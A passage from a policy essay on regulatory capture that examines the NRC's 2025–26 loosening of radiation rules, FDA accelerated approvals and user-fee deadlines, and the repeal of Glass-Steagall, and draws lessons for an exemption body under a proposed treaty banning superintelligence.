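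The threshold of $5,200 per person-rem works out to roughly $10 million for each death avoided, based on the usual estimate of about one fatal cancer per 2,000 person-rem. That is close to the value American agencies generally put on a life. The NRC took the threshold from a report it wrote in 2022, well before the present campaign.

Other parts of the proposal are harder to defend as tidying up:

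- Workers could receive up to 10 rem in a single year if they stayed within 25 rem over five years, according to ASNT, the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. The NRC expects companies to use this sparingly, for jobs such as refuelling.
- The NRC could allow higher public doses case by case.
- Plants could release more radioactive material before they had to act. Lyman singled out this change when he warned that some doses could rise.

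Builders of new reactors have more to gain from looser radiation limits than owners of existing plants do. The NRC estimates that the industry would save about $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's roughly 95 operating reactors, each would save only about $100,000. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, does not expect much to change at existing plants, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). For Valar's new design, changing the limits would save $1 million to $2 million in shielding per reactor, according to an Energy Department memo that ProPublica saw. Some builders of new reactors want to move them around the country and run them close to workers and the public, where heavy shielding is a serious expense.

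Peltzman's model predicts this sort of result. The builders got much of what they wanted, but the NRC did not loosen the dose limits, the change the public would have most easily understood and resented.

### What was final by December 2026

More than eighteen months after Trump's order, most of the NRC's new rules were still proposals:

| Change | Effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
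| Energy Department orders | Cut safety and security requirements for experimental reactors | In use |
| Designs already authorised by the Energy or War Department | Builders can cite the earlier authorisation when they apply to the NRC | Final since October |
| Reactor safeguards committee | Limits an independent panel's reviews to new or significant safety issues | Issued as final, but open to comment until December 17 |
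| Removal of ALARA | Replaces it with steps that depend on the dose | Proposed in July; no final version found |
| Reactor licensing overhaul | Rewrites licensing, oversight and siting rules | Proposed in July |
| Microreactor licensing | Creates separate rules for very small reactors | Proposed in May |

The October rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It matters because it lets a company test a reactor under the Energy Department's looser system of shortened orders and then use the results to support a commercial application to the NRC. Applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and explain any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one. Whether this provides a real second check will depend on how carefully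 the NRC's remaining staff review the applications.

The safeguards committee is another check. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's outside experts have advised on reactor hazards since the AEC's time, and that the committee's own chairman supports the narrower role. The investment writer Gayed (2026) told readers in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* that 85 licence renewals had "lost a bottleneck".

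### Was it capture?

Policy has clearly moved towards what the builders wanted, and they clearly worked for it. The benchmark and the causal link that Carpenter and Moss's test requires are harder to establish.

If every extra dose does some harm, as the NRC's own science holds, the agency should require any protection that costs less than the harm it prevents. Replacing ALARA with a sensible price per person-rem could meet that standard, or even improve on ALARA, which inspectors applied unevenly. The Energy Department's orders do much worse. According to ProPublica's sources, the department left its own radiation health experts out of the deliberations, and outsiders had no chance to point out which of the 750 pages mattered.

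The companies saw the drafts and had friends choosing officials, so they very likely influenced the details of the changes. They may have had less influence on the scale. Trump wanted more electricity for AI and more control over independent agencies of every kind, and he would probably have pressured the NRC without any help from Valar.

The Energy Department's orders therefore look like corrosive capture, though the companies' role in causing them is somewhat uncertain. The NRC's rules are a weaker case so far. Its commissioners rejected the order's view of radiation science. Josh Freed of Third Way, a centrist think tank that supports nuclear power, wrote in Nuclear News (2026) that all five commissioners had put safety first in new designs despite pressure to skip important steps.

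### Political control came first

The NRC had finished so little of the new rules that their text cannot have been the main channel of influence. Its behaviour changed much sooner. In June 2026 it renewed the licences of two reactors at the Hatch plant in Georgia in under a year, when such renewals had averaged about two and a half years. The faster pace may be purely beneficial, and the NRC had begun to speed up before Trump returned to office. But its lawyers also withdrew from a licensing hearing, citing "limited resources", which the judge said had not happened in over 20 years. One official working on the new rules told ProPublica that colleagues now hesitate to raise anything the industry or the White House might dislike.

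Staff departures therefore mattered more than changes to the rules, and the damage from them may last longer. A later commission could restore ALARA by majority vote, but it could not recover the lost experience of several hundred people that way.

The president's control over the NRC mattered most, because it led to most of the other changes. Trump ordered the new rules and the staff cuts, and he showed the commissioners what could happen to those who objected. In February 2025 he had also required independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review. If the NRC and the reviewers cannot agree, the president decides.

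Political control did not always help the builders. In May 2025 the NRC's commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule to regulate fusion separately from ordinary nuclear power, but the draft went to the White House in July and was still there the following February. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long argued for relaxing excessive safety standards, resigned in the summer of 2025. She cited family reasons, but people who knew of her conversations told Camacho that she felt passed over for chair and might have resigned in protest or because she expected to lose her job. Judi Greenwald, whose Nuclear Innovation Alliance supports many of the new rules, wants the NRC to regain more of its independence, partly because the public may not trust reactors approved by a weakened regulator.

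Nieh rejects the idea that the agency has given up its judgment, saying, "Independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026). He has a point, since an elected president should have some influence over energy policy. But that influence also gives a builder who can persuade the president a way to bypass five commissioners and several thousand staff.

An AI guardian would not resign or worry about losing its job, so builders could not weaken enforcement as they might at the NRC. They could still put pressure on the people around it. The draft superintelligence treaty, for example, gives its Director-General a say over exemptions, so builders would have good reason to lobby over who got the job. No one president could replace the delegates of fifteen governments, a protection the NRC never had. But without any change to the ban's text, each government could replace its own delegate, and a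 few powerful governments could press for a Director-General who shared their views.

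## What happened when drug companies and patients sought faster approvals?

Drug companies usually want permission for one product at a time, whereas reactor builders wanted general rules loosened. American law forbids the sale of any new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so every approval is a small exemption from a standing ban. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) counts more than 10,000 applications to the FDA since 1950 and over 1,500 approvals of drugs with new molecular structures. An amendment body that granted exemptions from a ban on superintelligence would do similar work, though probably with far fewer cases to learn from.

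### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was weak and kept sending the application back as incomplete, although the company called and visited repeatedly. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug harmed around 10,000 children worldwide, but very few of them were in the United States.

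Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and by the early summer of 1962 the industry's allies had stripped out much of his bill. In July the *Washington Post* told the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. Congress then unanimously passed a stronger bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer sell it just because the FDA had not replied in time.

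So the public's diffuse interest in safety beat the industry's concentrated interest, and a near miss at home was enough once people had seen the disaster abroad. But the public was frightened about safety, not patents, and Kefauver's proposal to weaken the drug patents that protected the industry's profits did not survive.

Carpenter notes that observers of the 1962 law credit Kelsey's refusal with much of the extra discretion that Congress gave the FDA. FDA officials also learned from it that the public would admire them for refusing to approve a drug.

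### The drug lag and AIDS

Doctors and economists were the first to argue for loosening the rules. After the 1962 law, companies brought out fewer new drugs, and some reached British patients years before American ones, a gap critics of the law called the "drug lag". Sam Peltzman, who published his model of regulation a few years later, argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. His critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and was falling in other countries too.

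Some people died because a drug's approval was delayed, but hardly anyone could identify them because their deaths looked like ordinary deaths from the disease.

AIDS changed that. In the 1980s the disease killed nearly everyone who developed it, usually within a couple of years. Many patients were young, angry and well connected to each other, and they knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for. In October 1988 more than a thousand activists from ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and police arrested over 170 of them. They had unlikely allies in Reagan administration officials who wanted less regulation of every kind and also favoured faster approvals.

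In Yandle's account, bootleggers and Baptists both wanted to keep a ban, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on moral grounds. Here, the drug companies that wanted to loosen one also had a moral ally in dying patients. The companies had complained about delay for 25 years with modest results, and the patients made the complaint respectable.

The FDA responded with *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For AIDS, the surrogate was the number of certain immune cells in the blood, which researchers can measure long before they know whether patients live longer. The company must then run more trials to confirm the benefit. *The Relationship Between FDA Expedited Programs and Post-Market Safety* (2016) dates accelerated approval to 1992, along with *priority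 review*, which gives important drugs a shorter review.

The promise to confirm the benefit later has proved hard to enforce. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff published a study of 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20. Withdrawing a drug can also take years. A trial of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed in 2019, but the FDA did not remove it from the market until 2023.

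Patients did not all want faster approvals. In 1994 members of the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to approve a new AIDS drug, saquinavir, until a large trial had shown what it did. Other activists were furious. By then AIDS patients had to choose between several half-tested drugs, so they had a strong interest in good evidence.

### Fees in return for deadlines

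The most lasting change was the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies agreed to pay the FDA to review their applications, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines and used the money to hire reviewers. It now aims to decide on nine out of ten applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the law as a bargain between the FDA, Congress and interest groups, intended to benefit patients and drug companies.

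The deadline is for a decision, so the FDA can meet it by rejecting a drug. Paying doesn't get a company's drug approved either. But if the FDA missed too many deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that pay its staff.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008, industry fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the early 2020s, industry fees, including those from makers of generic drugs, paid for roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

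Congress has to renew the law every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry. That gives drug companies a regular chance to ask for changes when the FDA badly needs the talks to succeed. An amendment body that relied on builders' fees to pay its technical staff would be in a similar position.

### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that approvals bunched up before the FDA's review deadlines. Between 1993 and 2004 the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Approvals had not bunched up this way before 1992.

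They found that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market or got a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American label.

The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted he had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch". The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The difference remained, but those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings can change them a lot.

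Carpenter and colleagues tried again in 2012 with more drugs and more measures of harm. For timing they used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the rate of approval in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. For safety they used 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience:

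| Later event | Odds for drugs approved within two months before the deadline, relative to others |
|---|---|
| New black box warning | 3.27 times |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.54 times (not statistically significant) |

If 5% of other drugs got a black box warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean that about 15% of drugs in the deadline group got one. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when officials are supposed to settle the label and plan how to manage the risks. If so, a rushed approval may hurt patients even when approving the drug was the right decision.

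In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 data contain clear errors and that the analysis omits obvious confounding variables. They say the link was neither robust nor statistically significant after they corrected both problems. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had an interest in the answer, but Carpenter also had a published result to defend.

Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so end up near the deadline, which could bias all of these studies. But the comparison groups also include drugs whose reviews ran past the deadline, and those should be the most difficult of all.

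Research on approval speed in general is just as divided. *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) found no association between review time and serious side effects after controlling for novelty and other factors. A study summarised in AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions* did find an association. *Speed vs safety in the FDA’s new drug approvals* (Doshi, 2017) discusses evidence that drugs approved by expedited routes later needed more changes to their most serious warnings. Fewer than 5% of the changes to boxed warnings reported a lower risk.

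The bunching is beyond reasonable doubt. The extra harm is more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain even after thirty years of data on hundreds of drugs. This suggests that nobody could tell from an amendment body's first four or five exemptions whether pressure had worsened its judgment.

### Lives gained and lives lost

Even if the deadlines did let through some dangerous drugs, they may have been worth it. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 180,000 and 310,000 *life-years* (extra years of life for one person). It also estimated an extreme upper limit of about 56,000 life-years lost, by attributing to the law every drug submitted under it that later left the market for safety reasons and assuming that those drugs had helped nobody. On these figures, the gains were at least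 three times the losses.

NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates the gains from sales figures and from how long drugs took to reach and leave the market, and it lists several cautions. Its estimate of the losses has a bigger problem because it relies on reports of harm that doctors, patients and companies sent to the FDA voluntarily, and those miss most cases.

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after a six-month priority review, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those cases were fatal, the usual rate at the time, the lower estimate implies nearly 39,000 deaths. At 16 years of life lost per death, that is about 620,000 life-years, twice the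 highest estimate of the life-years gained from all the faster reviews.

Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model. A slower review might also have approved Vioxx, since the results of the large trial that first raised the alarm came out after the approval. The estimate is therefore not a fair measure of the harm the deadlines caused. Still, the case shows that a regulator can be right nearly every time and do more harm than good if its one mistake is big enough.

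### Favouring large firms without capture

Large, established drug companies get quicker approvals than small, new ones. According to research that Carpenter cites, the 1962 law also reduced innovation more among small firms than large ones. Stigler recommended inferring a law's true purpose from its effects, so he would have concluded that the large firms had captured the FDA.

Carpenter argues that this inference is wrong. In Carpenter's model the agency takes no bribes and has no favourites. It wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe, and it learns about each drug from trials whose results are noisy:

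*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*)

*X*(*t*) is the harm that the agency has observed by time *t*, *μ* is the drug's true danger, *σ* is the amount of noise and *z*(*t*) is random. The longer the agency waits, the better it can estimate *μ*, but waiting hurts it politically because patients want the drug. *A* is what the agency gains politically by approving the drug, and *δ* is the rate at which it discounts the future. An agency that knew *μ* exactly would approve any drug with *μ* below *δA*. An agency that is still unsure waits for an estimate lower than *δA*, because recalling a bad drug won't restore the agency's reputation and another month of data might prevent the mistake.

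Two kinds of favouritism follow, the first of which comes from familiarity. In the model, each drug's danger has one part specific to the drug and another that depends on how careful its maker is. The agency's uncertainty about the maker, measured as a variance, starts at 1 and falls to 1/(1 + *M*) after *M* approved drugs. The agency is therefore a tenth as uncertain about a company with nine approvals as about a newcomer, so it can decide sooner, even if the company's safety record is somewhat worse than average.

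The other advantage goes to whoever arrives first with a treatment for a disease. Carpenter assumes that patients with no treatment lobby hard and that patients who have one mostly stop. Leaving aside future drugs and the company's own political influence, the agency's gain from approving the *N*th drug for a disease is

*A* = *L* × *ψ* × *γ*ₙ × (1 − *γ*₁)(1 − *γ*₂)…(1 − *γ*ₙ₋₁)

where *L* is the number of patients, *ψ* is the number of people who press the agency for each patient, and each *γ* is the share of patients that a drug cures. For a disease with 100,000 patients, three supporters per patient and drugs that each cure 40%, the first drug is worth 120,000 to the agency, the second 72,000 and the third 43,200. The first gets the quickest approval and the second suffers the largest drop, even if the two drugs are equally good. Large firms tend to enter new fields first, so they benefit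 most.

AIDS activists behaved roughly as the model assumes. They put heavy pressure on the FDA while it was reviewing ddI, one of the first AIDS drugs. To protest the $8,000 price of AZT, they instead chained themselves up at the New York Stock Exchange, and the manufacturer cut the price to $6,400.

Under this theory, an amendment body might give its first exemption to the largest AI laboratory simply because its inspectors had known that laboratory for ten years. This is one reason the capture test requires evidence of what the industry did as well as evidence of who gained.

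Carpenter's model does allow for a company's political influence, which makes the other advantages larger, so a single decision can mix honest and captured behaviour. The model also treats pressure from patients and companies as separate. In 2004 Carpenter wrote that the vast majority of patient groups had no connection to the industry. In 2017, however, Matthew McCoy and colleagues reported that at least 83% of 104 large American patient groups took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. A group can take such money and still say what its members think, but an official cannot easily tell whether it is speaking for its members or its funders.

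### Aducanumab

The FDA's approval of aducanumab in 2021 is a good case for comparing the two theories. The American company Biogen developed the drug for Alzheimer's disease, for which the FDA had approved no new drug since 2003. Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but there was dispute over whether this helps people think and remember.

Biogen stopped two large trials of the same design in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. That October, it announced that one trial had turned out positive once more data were included. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The drug showed no benefit in the other trial. Biogen and FDA staff worked closely together on the reanalysis and presented the results to the FDA's outside advisers in a joint document. The agency's own statisticians opposed approval.

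When the advisers met in November 2020, ten said the positive trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain and none said it could. FDA officials had told them that amyloid was not under consideration as a surrogate endpoint. Seven months later, the FDA granted accelerated approval with amyloid as the surrogate. Three advisers resigned, and Biogen's share price rose 38% in a day.

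Carpenter's theory can explain much of this without capture. About six million Americans had the disease, their families were desperate, and no existing drug slowed it, so *L* and *ψ* were large and there was almost nothing to reduce them. The Alzheimer's Association, the leading patient group, campaigned for approval. Biogen provided a small part of its income, but the group would very likely have campaigned without that money.

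The theory explains the joint document and the late change of standard less well. Two committees of the House of Representatives concluded in December 2022 that the process had been "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year. The FDA's internal review had found the contacts appropriate.

Aducanumab's approval meets the first two parts of the capture test fairly clearly, because the advisers' vote provides a benchmark and the FDA departed from it in Biogen's favour. Causation is harder to establish. Biogen plainly helped to shape how the FDA saw the evidence, but the official in charge of the review seems to have believed in the drug, and patients were asking for the same decision. The scientific idea behind the drug was not absurd either, since a similar drug, lecanemab, slowed patients' decline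 by a modest 27% in a later trial.

If approving aducanumab was a mistake, it did not last. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, partly because its benefit was unproven. Few people could afford the initial price of $56,000 a year themselves, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. Congress also let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Medicare, with its own budget and its own judgment, had in effect overruled the FDA. Most plans for an AI-enforced ban have no such independent body, since the guardian would carry out whatever the amendment body decided.

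### Vouchers and fees in 2026

Marty Makary, who became FDA commissioner in 2025, went much further on speed than the 1992 law. In June 2025 the agency announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which offered a review in one to two months for products that served one of five national priorities. The FDA awarded 22 vouchers, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk both received vouchers for obesity drugs in November 2025, on the same day they announced price agreements with President Trump. Affordability was one of the priorities, so these awards were within the rules, but they also meant a company could get a faster safety review by giving the government something unrelated to safety.

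*FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reports that experts repeatedly questioned how the FDA chose the voucher winners. Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. The Cancer Letter's *FDA shelves Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher program* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in November that the agency was phasing the programme out, but the health department says the pilot is still running. The FDA also seems to have paused publishing its drug rejection letters, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026). Outsiders use those letters to check whether the FDA treats companies alike.

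Makary had also announced several policies in medical journals instead of through formal rules, and the FDA has since retreated from some of them, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. In October 2026 the FDA set out a new framework for reviewing drugs for rare diseases. An analyst quoted in Jensen (2026), *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, thought it might leave investors with less of a "guessing game". More predictable reviews can help companies without lowering the standard of evidence.

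The vouchers barely outlasted the commissioner who created them, because creating them had not required Congress. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term, so policies may keep changing with each new leader.

User fees have lasted 34 years because Congress, the industry and the FDA all depend on them. The current law expires on September 30, 2027, and the FDA has published its proposed terms for the next five years, summarised in Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, calls the proposal the first such deal in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before it, with less hiring. This doesn't suggest that the industry is using money to gain more influence over the FDA, although companies may simply be content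 with what they have.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) urges Congress to renew the user-fee law well before it expires, and warns that a lapse could lengthen reviews and delay treatments for patients with no alternative. It also claims that the drug lag has reversed, with 70% of new medicines reaching patients abroad first in 1992 and about 70% now winning their first approval in the United States. The Chamber credits the fee law alone, which is too generous, but the change is large and few patients would want to undo it.

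### When the people asking would otherwise die

Some of the patients who want the ban on unapproved drugs loosened say they will die if it isn't, and they are often right. Nobody died because railways kept heavy trucks off the road in Texas. Officials have to give a dying patient a reason for refusing, whereas they can dismiss a company's request as greed.

Would-be builders of superintelligence would also have patients as allies, and far more of them. Around 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure. If a ban lasted for decades, each year would bring new patients with a reason to oppose it, and builders would gladly pay for them to travel to the amendment body's meetings. Most of these patients would be sincere, and their side would have lives as well as profits at stake.

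The AIDS activists' best argument does not apply to superintelligence. They demanded the right to take risks with their own bodies, and a patient who took ddI too early mostly endangered themselves. Someone who asks for a superintelligence to cure their cancer is asking everyone else to take the risk too, including healthy people and people who would refuse.

The FDA also helps some patients without lowering its general standard for approval. It often lets seriously ill people who have no other option take a drug that is still in trials. The draft superintelligence treaty's exemption for medical technology could do something similar by allowing AI that designs medicines but is far too narrow to be dangerous. If Carpenter is right that patients stop lobbying once they have a treatment, the builders would also lose some of their most persuasive supporters each time the permitted systems cured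 a disease.

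## What happened when banks sought relief from financial rules?

Banks had no allies as sympathetic as the dying patients who sided with drug companies, but they still undid most of a ban that Congress had imposed on them in 1933. The ban, part of the Glass-Steagall Act, separated commercial banking (taking deposits and making loans) from investment banking (selling and trading securities such as shares and bonds). Congress repealed the separation in 1999, after regulators had spent more than a decade letting banks work around it.

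### Why Congress split the banks

American banks failed in waves between 1930 and 1933. A Senate investigation under the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora blamed part of the trouble on companies affiliated with large commercial banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act*, these affiliates speculated in their own banks' shares and unloaded securities on depositors who wanted disinterested advice. Congress responded with four sections of the Banking Act of 1933:

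- Section 16 stops banks from selling new issues of most securities or dealing in them, with exceptions such as government bonds.
- Section 20 stopped banks from having affiliates "engaged principally" in that business.
- Section 21 stops securities firms from taking deposits.
- Section 32 stopped banks and securities firms from sharing directors.

J.P. Morgan & Co. had done both commercial and investment banking. It kept the commercial bank, and some of its partners left to set up Morgan Stanley.

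Rich securities firms, the bootleggers in Yandle's terms, defended the ban. It spared them from competing with banks for underwriting fees (what a company pays to have its new shares or bonds sold), and they repeatedly sued regulators who tried to let banks back in.

But securities firms could still compete with banks. In the 1970s, inflation pushed market interest rates above the legal cap on what banks could pay depositors, so savers moved their money into funds run by securities firms. Large companies also found it cheaper to borrow from investors than from banks. So the banks had a fair complaint about the rules as well as a motive to lobby against them. They also fit Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's theory that declining industries lobby hardest.

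### From 5% to 25%

Bank regulators learned how to loosen the ban from a case they lost. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had let banks offer something much like a mutual fund. In 1971 the Supreme Court blocked it, but said courts should give "great weight" to an agency's reasonable reading of the law. The OCC had not offered one. From then on, the OCC and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, wrote long legal justifications for each new permission, and judges upheld most of the permissions.

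Section 20 was the easiest to reinterpret, because somebody had to decide what "engaged principally" meant. In 1987 three large banking groups asked the Fed to let subsidiaries underwrite some of the barred securities. One applicant argued that a company was "principally" engaged only in its largest activity, which would have allowed barred business to make up nearly half of revenue. The Fed chose a stricter reading and set the limit at 5%, but later raised it twice:

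| Year in force | Barred business as a share of revenue | Most that a subsidiary with $900 million of permitted revenue could earn from barred business |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 5% | $47 million |
| 1989 | 10% | $100 million |
| 1997 | 25% | $300 million |

The last column shows that the final step, which raised the limit from 10% to 25%, tripled the barred business that such a subsidiary could do, because the limit applied to total revenue. A subsidiary could also increase its allowance by trading more government bonds.

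The Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996), which announced the increase, gave two main reasons for it. After nine years of supervision, the Board was persuaded that subsidiaries near the 10% limit were not principally in the securities business. The subsidiaries also now handled riskier securities, which earn higher fees, so the same amount of activity produced more revenue. Both reasons are plausible, although the Fed had itself allowed the riskier securities in 1989.

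Of the 42 public comments on the proposal, 26 came from banks and their trade groups, several of which wanted a limit of 49%. Only three came from the securities industry. A community group warned that banks would neglect poorer neighbourhoods and that a fall in the securities markets could damage confidence in the banks, but hardly anyone else spoke for depositors.

The Securities Industry Association predicted that a 25% limit would let banks join with the country's largest investment banks, which could make section 20 meaningless. Large banks did begin buying investment banks in 1997, starting with Bankers Trust's purchase of Alex. Brown. The association also expected banks to lose interest in new legislation once they got relief, but the banks kept lobbying for full repeal.

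The Fed proposed the increase soon after Congress failed to repeal the act, when the busiest subsidiaries were close to the 10% limit, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers*. The Fed said it had delayed its review in the hope that Congress would act. In August 1997 it also removed three restrictions on dealings between banks and these subsidiaries, according to FindLaw's *Removal of Three Section 20 Firewalls Enhances Opportunities for One-stop Shopping*. Only Congress could repeal section 20, but a majority of the Fed's governors could change the percentage, much as a majority of the Council could raise the training limit under the draft superintelligence treaty.

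### Repeal

In April 1998 Citicorp, the largest American bank, agreed to merge with Travelers, which owned insurance companies and an investment bank. The law gave the merged company, Citigroup, at least two years to sell the businesses that a banking group was not allowed to own. Citigroup would then have to break itself up unless Congress changed the law. Sanford Weill, the head of Travelers, lobbied successfully for the change, according to PBS.

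Congress repealed sections 20 and 32 in November 1999 by 90 votes to 8 in the Senate and 362 to 57 in the House, so the repeal would have passed even under a three-quarters rule.

The majorities were so large partly because the ban had lost its bootleggers, the businesses that benefited from it. Securities firms and insurers could no longer keep banks out of their business, and many now wanted to merge with banks. Seven members of the Securities Industry Association had already written to the Fed in 1996 to disagree with the association. Companies that sold permitted AI might similarly defend a ban on superintelligence until exemptions for their rivals made it useless to them.

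Barth, Brumbaugh and Wilcox, in *The Repeal of Glass-Steagall and the Advent of Broad Banking*, describe the new law as "ratifying, rather than revolutionizing" banking. They attribute repeal to good experience with the earlier loosening and to research on the years before 1933, an explanation different from capture. The Fed's 1996 notice cites some of that research. Several economists had found that bonds sold by bank affiliates in the 1920s did no worse than other bonds, and sometimes better, so Pecora may have exaggerated the original problem.

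By Carpenter and Moss's tests, the banks' effort and the change in policy are both obvious, but the benchmark is doubtful because the banks may have been pushing for a reasonable change.

### Did repeal help to cause the 2008 crisis?

Less than ten years after repeal, the United States had its worst financial crisis since the Great Depression, and Citigroup needed a $45 billion government rescue. Thomas Hoenig, a senior official at the agency that insures bank deposits, argued that repeal had let the risk-taking culture of trading firms replace the caution of commercial banks. A European Central Bank study gives this view some support. It found that securities from groups that combined the two businesses had a significantly higher default rate than those from independent investment banks. The combined groups seemed to have lowered their standards to win customers in a market new to them.

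There are good reasons to doubt that repeal was the main cause:

- The losses began with mortgages, which Glass-Steagall had always let banks make and hold.
- Companies that were not banks made many of the bad loans and sold them to investment banks, which the act had never prevented.
- Section 16 still limited banks' purchases of private mortgage securities, because Congress had not repealed it.
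- Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, the investment banks whose collapses marked the crisis, were not part of commercial banking groups.

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed at the time, argued that the old law would have made things worse by preventing the commercial bank JPMorgan from taking over Bear Stearns. Canada did not separate commercial and investment banking, and its banks came through the crisis well. McDonald, a former financial regulator writing for the Cato Institute, thinks people "leapt to the conclusion" that repeal was to blame. In their 2016 platforms, both main US parties nevertheless promised to bring the act back.

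The calm decades after 1933 don't settle the matter, because the same law created deposit insurance. Insured depositors have little reason to rush to withdraw their money, whatever else their bank does.

Repeal probably made the crisis somewhat worse but did not cause it. Other changes, which few voters heard of, may have done more damage. In 2000 Congress exempted most financial derivatives from regulation. Regulators let banks hold less capital against complex securities, and the Fed declined to enforce consumer protection laws against nonbank mortgage lenders within banking groups.

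### Lobbying and votes before the crisis

Igan and Mishra (2011), in *Three's Company*, tried to measure how lobbying affected laws like these. They collected 47 financial regulation bills from 1999 to 2006 on which mortgage-related firms had lobbied, and classified 32 as loosening the rules for lenders and 15 as tightening them. Five of the 32 became law, but none of the 15 did, all of which were attempts to restrain predatory lending. Chance alone would produce a gap like this about one time in eight. Financial firms spent an average of $3.9 million lobbying on each bill, roughly 175 times as much as consumer groups.

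When a bill fails, someone in Congress often introduces a similar one later. Igan and Mishra looked at whether each of 790 legislators went from opposing deregulation on one version of a bill to supporting it on the next, which happened in 6% of 32,390 cases. Their statistics allow for each legislator's circumstances in a given two-year Congress, and for any momentum behind a particular type of bill. They found these associations:

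| Difference | Change in the chance of switching towards deregulation |
|---|---|
| Nearly three times as much lobbying money (one standard deviation) | +37 percentage points |
| A lobbyist on the bill had worked for the legislator or for one of the legislator's committees | +2.5 points |
| One standard deviation more in campaign contributions | +0.9 points |

The link with lobbying money was almost twice as strong when the lobbyist had such a connection.

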